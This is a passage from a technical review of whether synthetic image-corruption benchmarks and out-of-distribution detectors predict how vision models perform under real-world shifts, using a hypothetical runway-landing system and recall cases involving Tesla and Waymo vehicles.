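Laugros and colleagues also tested how well different lists predict natural shifts. They generated 1,000 random lists of each type and correlated the models' accuracy losses on each list with their losses on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches.

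| Corruptions in each list | Total | Average correlation with the natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 6 | 0.668 |
| Two from each of three categories | 6 | 0.694 |
| One from each of six categories | 6 | 0.716 |
| Three from each of four categories | 12 | 0.720 |
| Two from each of six categories | 12 | 0.740 |
| Three from each of six categories | 18 | 0.748 |

Longer lists that covered more categories predicted real-world scores better. Balance across categories also helped. Among lists of 12 corruptions that covered all six categories, the average correlation fell from 0.740 for balanced lists to 0.680 for the most lopsided ones. ImageNet-C is lopsided, since seven of its 15 corruptions are noises or blurs. All these differences are fairly small. Going from the worst type of list in the table to the best would raise the chance of picking the better of two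 models from about 73% to 77%.

The balanced lists had higher average correlations than both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a related suite that measures how often a model's answer changes between slightly altered versions of a picture. Those two averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. But both predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better than the balanced lists did, with correlations above 0.85, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

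### From 0.85 to 0.24

For ImageNetV2, one study found a correlation above 0.85 and another found 0.24. The studies used different models, and Taori and colleagues left the standard models out of their calculation, but the different robustness measures alone could explain most of the gap. Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. They say their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but that is hard to believe, because the models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on Instagram pictures.

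A standard formula shows how much an adjustment of this kind can matter. If scores x and y have a correlation of r_xy, and both are also correlated with ordinary accuracy z, the correlation that remains after removing the influence of z is:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose scores on synthetic corruptions and real-world shifts have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary accuracy. After controlling for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between them falls to (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.21. The same models could therefore support both the claim that synthetic scores predict real-world scores and the claim that they add little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts.

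Correlations between raw accuracies are most useful to developers who have only corruption scores and want the model that will get more images right under a shift. Developers nearly always know each model's ordinary accuracy too, in which case the adjusted correlation indicates how much the corruption tests add. The drop in accuracy is the least useful of the three measures for choosing a model, because a model that performs badly everywhere can have a very small drop.

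### Simulated and real bad weather

For street scenes, researchers can compare a simulated condition with the real one. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested Cityscapes-trained segmentation models on ACDC's photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow, and on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity. The scores are mean IoU, not adjusted for performance on clean images.

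| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models. That is reasonable for the average and impressive for snow, since the synthetic flakes look quite unlike real snow to a person. But the frost effect predicted performance in real fog much better than the fog effect did, which should worry anyone who relies on a single entry in a list. One likely reason is that the fog effect ignores distance. The low figure for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness effect makes pictures lighter.

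Differences in overall model quality probably account for part of the correlation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found a strong correlation between ordinary performance and performance on the worst corruption for object detectors, and a positive one for segmentation models. The models in the street-scene study range from an early 2015 design to much stronger ones from 2023, so some would probably score higher than others in any weather. Without adjusting for ordinary performance, we can't tell how much the corruption scores add to the prediction.

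The comparison also provides limited evidence about shifts that are not on the synthetic list. Snow and fog are on the list, so their results test how closely the simulations match real conditions. Rain and night are not, but the overall correlation mixes them with snow and fog. A high correlation for rain alone would have been better evidence for the ranking claim. The runway developers could reasonably take a good score on simulated snow as a good sign for real snow, but they would learn little about glare.

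### Real lamps and camera settings

A camera can also change a picture before any software processes it. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

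In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on a small set of images, with different alterations each time. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Alterations in the further training | Ordinary images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| All of these, plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
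| Cropping, resizing and flipping, plus real changes of light and camera settings | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Everything above | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. A developer choosing by ImageNet-C score would have picked the slightly worse network for a real camera. The loss is small and was measured after further training on about 1,000 original pictures, so it might not recur with full training. In a second experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with the same two techniques scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for a plain one. But the augmented network had also trained on a larger dataset, and either difference could explain the gain.

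In the second experiment, which compared 11 networks, ordinary accuracy was also a good guide to the order of the models. In 49 of the 55 pairs, the network with the higher accuracy on the original pictures was also better on average over 27 combinations of camera settings. But ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to the level of accuracy on the photographs, which ranged from 50% to 80%, compared with 86% to 95% on the originals.

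The camera settings affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. With the lamps on, the plain ResNet-50 was right on 79% of the pictures at the best settings, 34% with automatic exposure and 4.5% at the worst settings. Automatic exposure aims for pictures that look good to people, and every model did worse with it than on the originals. This is a serious problem for the level claim, because an error rate measured with one camera may not apply to the same model behind another. The runway detector could have this problem even on a dry evening, because a camera facing a low sun is likely to shorten its exposure, which darkens the runway.

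A screen emits its own light, so switching on a lamp changes the picture on it much less than it changes how a real object looks. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the successor dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting and has 192,000 test images. Prints do reflect the light in the room, but a flat sheet of paper can't reproduce a bright reflection moving along a wet runway.

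### Beyond ImageNet

Most of these comparisons use ImageNet, where accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted images are unusually closely linked. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similarly strong links for satellite images and photographs of wild animals. These links held across different model designs, amounts of training data and training times. The links were weaker for some of the synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of human tissue images from different hospitals.

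Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, checked this on a much wider range of tasks. They took nine network designs already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on other datasets, such as drawings, car interiors and wildlife-camera pictures. They tested more than 31,000 networks on 172 pairs of datasets, each made up of a familiar dataset and a shifted one with the same classes. When they plotted accuracy on the familiar datasets against accuracy on the shifted ones, they found four typical patterns.

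| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A rising line | Ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy |
| A vertical line | Models with almost the same ordinary accuracy differ widely under the shift |
| A flat line near zero | Every model fails under the shift, however good it was before |
| A shapeless cloud | The two accuracies are almost unrelated |

Accuracy on shifted images never fell as ordinary accuracy rose, so improving ordinary accuracy was at worst useless. But the vertical line, where models with the same ordinary accuracy differ on shifted images, is a problem for developers whose candidate models all score 99% on ordinary images, because the ordinary test can't distinguish them. The flat line bears on the level and completeness claims, because good ordinary scores didn't predict that every model would fail on the shifted images.

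The study also compared ways of predicting which networks would do well under a given shift. Of the measures that need only the familiar dataset, ordinary error was the best predictor on average. Errors under 17 synthetic corruptions were also strongly correlated with errors under the natural shifts, but they added little once the researchers had adjusted for ordinary error. Taori and colleagues found the same on a much less varied set of tasks, so this result is probably the best evidence that corruption scores mostly measure general quality. As a partial exception, corruption scores predicted more when networks trained on artificial images, such as clip art or computer-generated scenes, were tested on real ones, as a runway detector trained on synthetic images would be.

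The best predictor was a network's error on other natural shifts of the same task. It added a lot of information even after the adjustment for ordinary error, and Wenzel and colleagues recommend using it as the most reliable way to choose a model. The developers of a runway detector, for example, could collect real footage at dusk, in haze and over snow, and choose the model that does best on all of it. However, the shifts within one of the study's tasks are often closely related, such as several styles of drawing, so the method may do less well on a condition that differs more from the collected footage, such as glare.

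The designs kept nearly the same order on shifted images, but their error rates were much higher than on familiar ones. Averaged over all the pairs of datasets, the best design's error rate rose from 10.1% to 36.4%, and the worst design's rose from 14.5% to 44.3%. An error budget based on the familiar images would have been too low by a factor of about three.

More recent work has not found a general rule for when ordinary accuracy is enough. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in which the mix of labels from each data source changes between training and use. It measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. Five runs are few, and this kind of shift is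 a different problem from fog or glare, but the result fits the vertical pattern, in which models that perform similarly before a shift can differ after it.

Another approach is to wait for pictures of the new condition and estimate accuracy without labelling them. One such method runs several models on the same pictures and estimates their accuracy from how often they agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, the rank correlation between agreement and true performance was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. The operators of a landing system could try this after collecting pictures on a few wet evenings.

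## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and the covariate and semantic categories

Developers who cannot predict how a model will perform in an unlisted condition might still be able to switch it off when that condition arises. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that runs beside the model, scores how familiar each incoming image is, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The landing system could then hand control back to the pilot. Developers would no longer have to list every hazard, but only if the detector works on kinds of unfamiliar images they never tested.

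### Scores and thresholds

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability that a network's softmax output assigns to any class. Suppose a network labels small crops of airfield pictures as runway, taxiway or parking apron. A clear runway produces logits of 4, 1 and 0, so its MSP is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94%. A supermarket car park produces logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, for an MSP of 51%. A detector with a threshold of 60% accepts the runway and flags the car park as unfamiliar.

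Other scores measure distance between the network's internal summaries of images, known as features. Developers average the features of the training images in each class c to get a centre μ_c, and calculate a matrix Σ that records how widely the features vary around the centres. For an image with features h, the squared Mahalanobis distance from class c is:

d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The detector raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the centre of the runway class is at (2, 5). An image at (4, 5) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, and one at (2, 7) has 2²/0.25 = 16. Both are two units from the centre, but the second is much more unusual because runway images vary much less in that direction.

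To see how researchers grade detectors, suppose the airfield network's confidence is 0.9 on 16 familiar crops, 0.6 on three and 0.4 on one. It also receives five crops that belong to none of its classes:

| Unfamiliar crop | Confidence | Familiar crops with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| River with two bridges | 0.95 | 0 of 20 |
| Motorway | 0.7 | 16 of 20 |
| Car park | 0.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Ploughed field | 0.3 | 20 of 20 |
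| Lake | 0.2 | 20 of 20 |

A threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar crops, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five unfamiliar images, the river and the motorway, so the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR@95) is 40%. The other common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Here that holds for 75 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

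Papers define FPR@95 differently. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) note in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that some researchers use it for the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, this share would be 100%, because a threshold strict enough to catch the river also rejects every runway. The figures below use the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

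A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images raises a false alarm on one in 20. At ten frames a second, the last 83 seconds of an approach produce about 830 frames, so an ordinary landing would set off about 40 false alarms. A working system would need a more lenient threshold, which lets more unfamiliar images through, or a rule for combining frames.

### Which shifts should set off the alarm?

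Most benchmarks count an image as OOD only if it shows a new class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark that covers about 40 methods. Its ImageNet test takes unfamiliar images from five datasets and groups them as "near" or "far" by how hard they are to detect. The standard version contains no corrupted images of known classes, so it would leave out the imaginary landing.

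In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued that detectors should flag new classes but tolerate covariate shift. OpenOOD v1.5 tests this by adding ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C to the images a detector should accept. The table shows AUROC for three scores on a ResNet-50. GradNorm uses the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

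| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most methods lost more than 10 points on the near images. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training the classifier with AugMix, a technique for coping with corruptions, also helped to detect new classes, raising SHE's full-spectrum score on near images to 69.7%.

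Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum rule by arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. A detector that rejects every blurry dog also wastes the classifier's ability to recognise some of them. But once the shifted images were included, the ResNet-50 correctly classified only 54% of the images counted as familiar. The benchmark treats an alarm on any of these images as a mistake, even if the network misclassified the image. In a landing system, many of the alarms on misclassified images would be useful.

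Other researchers want detectors to flag covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as separate axes and argues that a system used at night needs a covariate-shift detector, because it may perform worse even if every object is familiar. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also tests whether detectors catch covariate shifts. Whether an alarm for covariate shift counts as an error can therefore depend on the benchmark.

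The division is also hard to apply to some images. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) discuss a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles, which may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. If so, a cat belongs to a new class according to the labels but is an unusual example of a class the network has learned. A grass airstrip raises the same difficulty for a detector trained only on paved runways.

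The boundary between covariate and semantic shifts can also be gradual. A light dusting of snow on a runway is a covariate shift, but deep snow, like very thick fog, changes the correct answer too, and no particular depth separates the two cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no division with eight levels of each shift, which sort test images into 64 groups. The levels come from distances between network features, so a different network might sort the same images differently.

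An image can also have both shifts at once, as a photo of a river in fog might. The detector should flag the river but, under the full-spectrum rule, ignore the fog. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on corrupted images, and MSP's average AUROC for new classes was only 63%.

### What detectors respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to separate covariate and semantic shift. They took 31,807 photographs of 637 classes that are not among ImageNet's 1,000. Both sets of classes come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so their pictures were gathered in the same way. They removed classes that overlapped with ImageNet's and spent 26 hours checking the rest by eye.

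The table shows average AUROC over 13 networks. Max-Logit scores an image by its largest logit, ViM combines logits and features, ASH-B simplifies the features before scoring, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images. OpenImage-O is an older dataset of classes absent from the training data, drawn from a different source.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs against OpenImage-O | Ordinary photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
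|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. Much of its apparent ability to detect new classes may therefore have been a response to differences in how the images were collected. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually rated a sketch of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one.

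Even untrained networks showed some of this bias. When Yang and colleagues gave five networks random weights, so that no image could be familiar, the detectors still tended to rate blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. In another test, a trained classifier still identified an ostrich correctly, with 98% confidence, after the picture was zoomed in. But two detectors that had scored the original picture higher than 99% of the new-class images scored the zoomed version higher than only about 61% of them.

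An alternative is to define the target as any input the model gets wrong. This avoids the argument over categories, because a runway in glare should then set off the alarm only if the model misses it. By this standard, plain MSP beat all the newer detectors in the ImageNet-OOD study. Max-Logit was 0.7 points better than MSP at separating ordinary photographs from new classes, but 2.8 points worse at separating correct answers from errors. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to familiar images the classifier had misread, but a safety monitor should give those images lower scores.

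How easily a detector finds a shift may also have little to do with how much the shift harms performance. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compared the two for models that predict patients' survival from medical images. Across 16 combinations of task and shift, the rank correlation between the loss of predictive performance and one detector's success was only 0.05. Some easily detected shifts did little damage, and some damaging shifts were hard to detect.

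### Does success on one set predict success on another?

The ranking claim does not hold well for detectors when the familiar data change. Tajwar and colleagues compared methods on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN, a modified softmax score, on 12. With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 7 pairs and ODIN on 3.

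Two simple datasets, built for the purpose, show why no score is always best. In the first, the unfamiliar points lay far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, so the classifier was very confident about them. MSP had an AUROC of 0%, and a distance score had 100%. In the second, the unfamiliar points lay close to the boundary and to a few stray training points, and MSP had 100% while the distance score had 32.5%.

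The much larger OpenOOD comparison also found no consistent winner. ASH, a relative of ASH-B, beat MSP by two points on ImageNet's near images but was 13 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10's near images. Results agreed more across different sets of unfamiliar images when the familiar images were the same. On ImageNet, methods that did better on far images generally did better on near ones too. Testing a method on listed unfamiliar images therefore gives some guidance about how it will do on others, as long as the model and its familiar images stay the same.

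Retraining the model can change how well a detector works. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original network, and then declined slightly. An update that makes a runway classifier more accurate could therefore make its detector worse, so developers would have to test the classifier and detector together again.

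Large pretrained models have not removed the problem. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. Each of seven detectors had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one of 17 familiar datasets. Replacing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in seven of 13 settings.

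Their explanation starts from the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 1, −2 and −3. MCM, the equivalent of MSP for these models, therefore measures how far the best match stands out from the rest (its sharpness) but not how good a match it is (its level). On a dataset of bird species, where level was the better clue, MCM accepted 23% of unfamiliar images and Max-Logit accepted 2%. On ImageNet, sharpness worked better. De la Jara and colleagues combined both clues with the original score and took the least familiar of the three results. This cut MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, but the method still accepted almost a third of unfamiliar images.

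*SABRE* (2026) reports that confidence-based detectors that worked on natural images did worse than chance on images of human tissue, where they scored normal samples as more unusual than real outliers. Density-based detectors such as Mahalanobis distance remained effective.

The level claim is no better supported on difficult new images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that was originally labelled an electric ray. With the best detector for each set, the FPR@95 of EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier, was 3.8 times as high on these photographs as on NINCO, an earlier benchmark. The best combination of a supervised classifier and one of 21 detectors used the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 and still accepted 64.4% of the photographs.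 Because these photographs had already misled human labellers, the figure shows the risk from close lookalikes and does not estimate the rate for unfamiliar images in general.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Developers can also fit a detector to examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit carries over to a source not used in fitting. They first ran the usual check, fitting each detector on half the images from an unfamiliar dataset and testing it on the other half. They then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on the other unfamiliar datasets. The table gives AUROC.

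| Familiar data | No fitting | Fitted and tested on the same dataset | Fitted on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The fitted detector in the table is linear and uses all the network's features. On ImageNet, only about a quarter of its improvement remained when the dataset changed. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than an unfitted score. It had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets instead of unfamiliarity. These results are probably the most direct evidence on whether success on listed OOD sets predicts success on others, and they count heavily against the level claim for detectors with many adjustable parameters.

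Lee and Kang also found that choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as many published methods do, did not inflate the results. The gap between the two tests shrank as they added more unfamiliar datasets to the fitting, so a longer list helps.

Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself on example outliers, has a similar weakness. In OpenOOD, it raised AUROC for CIFAR-100's near images from 80.3% to 88.3%, the best result of any method, but one of the two near test sets closely resembled the training outliers. On far images, it reached 81.4%, below several methods that used no outliers.

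For *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure lowered a classifier's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, because it trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of images. Improving the landing system's response to strange objects could therefore worsen its vision in fog.

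### The wrong question

The paper mainly argues that the usual scores do not measure whether an image comes from a new distribution. Confidence measures how strongly the model favours one known label over the others. It can be low for a familiar picture that contains two known objects and high for an unfamiliar one that fits a single label well. Distance measures how unusual the features are, but a classifier learns only features that help separate its own classes. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks can separate those classes without features that distinguish cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54% at detecting dogs as unfamiliar.

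To test how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on internet-scale data, its error stayed above 5% on ImageNet-OOD-style new classes. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse, largely because they could not identify which features mattered. Picking the best features for one unfamiliar dataset improved the Mahalanobis distance detector by over 10 points on average, but the same features could make it worse on another dataset.

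Modelling the familiar images directly does not solve the problem either. If π is the share of unfamiliar images in use, Bayes' rule gives:

p(OOD | x) = π·p(x | OOD) / [π·p(x | OOD) + (1 − π)·p(x | familiar)]

A perfect model of familiar images would supply only p(x | familiar). Developers would still need π and a description of the unfamiliar images, which they lack. Similarly, Fang and colleagues' learnability theorem shows that no detector works for every possible unfamiliar distribution.

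These detectors can still be useful even though they rely on an imperfect clue, and AUROCs above 90% on far images support this. The landing system's detector might well reject a lake or a shopping centre. But the argument explains why such results are weak evidence of how a detector will handle closer cases, like a river with two bridges.

### Monitors for a landing system

Dario and colleagues propose three kinds of monitor for runway detection. The first checks whether the aircraft is within the ODD, the second rejects images within the ODD that are unlike the training data, and the third checks the model's internal state or output for signs of error. The wet runway in the imaginary landing could pass the ODD check and still set off either of the other monitors. Conventional safety monitors apply rules to quantities that engineers can measure, but Dario and colleagues point out that a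 rule about a neuron's activity means little to a safety engineer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the network's internal state for the features the network relies on to locate the runway, and discards the answer if they are absent. This could catch a confident answer to a sharp picture, which other monitors might pass. It would presumably not help if a river activated the same features as a runway.

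Any learned monitor also needs evidence that it is reliable. Christensen and colleagues left neural OOD detectors out of their method for deriving an ODD partly because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

Ideally, that evidence would include a figure like the diagnostic coverage of the angle-of-attack vane. The equivalent for an OOD detector would be:

Coverage = Σₖ λₖ·dₖ / Σₖ λₖ

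Here λₖ is the rate at which images of kind k make the landing system fail dangerously, and dₖ is the share of those failures in which the alarm sounds. The numbers below are invented.

| Cause of failure | Share detected | Failures per million landings, region A | Failures per million landings, region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange object taken for a runway | 95% | 10 | 2 |
| Glare | 60% | 5 | 5 |
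| Unusual runway surface | 20% | 5 | 13 |

The same detector has a coverage of 67.5% in region A, which would count as "low" for a machine's safety system, and 37.5% in region B, which would count as "none". Benchmarks don't provide either column of failure rates. They measure detection on all the unfamiliar images in a dataset, including those the model handles correctly, and the number of images from each source depends on what researchers could collect. Krumpl and colleagues treat even π, the overall share of images in use that are unfamiliar, as unknown.

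To state a coverage figure, developers would need a representative sample of dangerous failures from service, including those that set off no alarm. They could find such failures by comparing the camera's runway position with an accurate satellite position on every landing. This would also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed. But to be 95% confident of 99% coverage, the level that counts as "high", they would need 299 consecutive dangerous failures that all set off an alarm. If one landing in 10,000 had a dangerous failure, collecting 299 would take about three million landings.

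## Failures in service compared with the lists

Official investigations and recall reports describe failures on real roads and flights. In the five cases below, they identify the condition the sensors or software faced, so a reader can look for it on lists that existed before the failure. The condition may have been listed and tested, listed but not handled, an unlisted combination of listed conditions, or absent from the lists.

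| Case | Condition | List and date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance | Sun glare, fog, airborne dust | PAS 1883, 2020 | Listed but not handled |
| Waymo robotaxi, April 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | PAS 1883, 2020 | Listed but not handled |
| Waymo robotaxis, April to November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes and ramps | PAS 1883, 2020 | Listed but not handled |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Person pushing a bicycle across a road, away from a crossing | Categories in Uber's own software, 2018 | Unlisted combination |
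| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | Brief false readings 1.2 seconds apart | Faults the flight-control software could filter, early 1990s | Unlisted combination |

None of the five failures is rated "listed and tested", mainly because public records rarely describe a maker's tests. None is rated "absent" either, but that result depends heavily on how broadly one reads the lists.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, while a human driver supervises. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into four crashes that happened in poor visibility with FSD on, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the causes of the poor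 visibility.

The investigation concerns a monitor much like those proposed for the landing system. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla had started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

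In 2020, three years before the fatal crash of November 2023, PAS 1883 listed fog, dust and the height and direction of the sun. ImageNet-C, from 2019, includes fog but not glare or dust. Tesla had built a monitor for poor visibility, so it must have known that this was a hazard.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training, validation and test data contained, and which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The investigation was still open in August, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

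The July letter also quotes a post in which Tesla nearly made the completeness claim. Tesla points out that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Glare is not rare, however, and although a large fleet certainly meets more rare scenes than any list contains, the miles help only if the company can find the failures in them. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA suspects that some went unreported as a result.

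### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a mandatory filing with NHTSA, explains that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had ended up in high water in the city on 4 April and had to be pulled out.

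PAS 1883, a public list, includes standing water. Waymo's own list was much less explicit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), sent to a Californian regulator that January, sets out the ODD the state had approved. That ODD includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. Flooding presumably falls under "other conditions" and so would be permitted. The letter does not govern Texas, but it shows how Waymo described its limits three months before the recall. Judged by this list alone, the verdict on flooding would be closer to "absent".

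The car noticed the water but responded wrongly, so a better image test would probably not have prevented this failure. Its vision could have scored perfectly on a corruption suite. According to the same letter, Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. Slowing down is sensible in fog, but it does not make deep water passable.

Waymo's interim fix was to narrow the ODD. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its robotaxis still got stuck in flash floods in Atlanta in May. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding came before any official flash-flood advisory, but that such alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer the paper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

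The restriction therefore had a weakness that any ODD can have, because Waymo enforced it largely through the weather when the hazard was water on the road. Weather is easier to monitor and usually gives some warning. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who called the pause responsible but said that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

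### Closed lanes

PAS 1883 lists road works, an ordinary hazard, among temporary structures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 occasions when the company's cars entered road works on freeways. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

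Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the road works. Only a failure of recognition would count against the vision system, and Waymo's wording leaves open whether there was one. By 29 June, all the affected cars had new software that addressed both problems.

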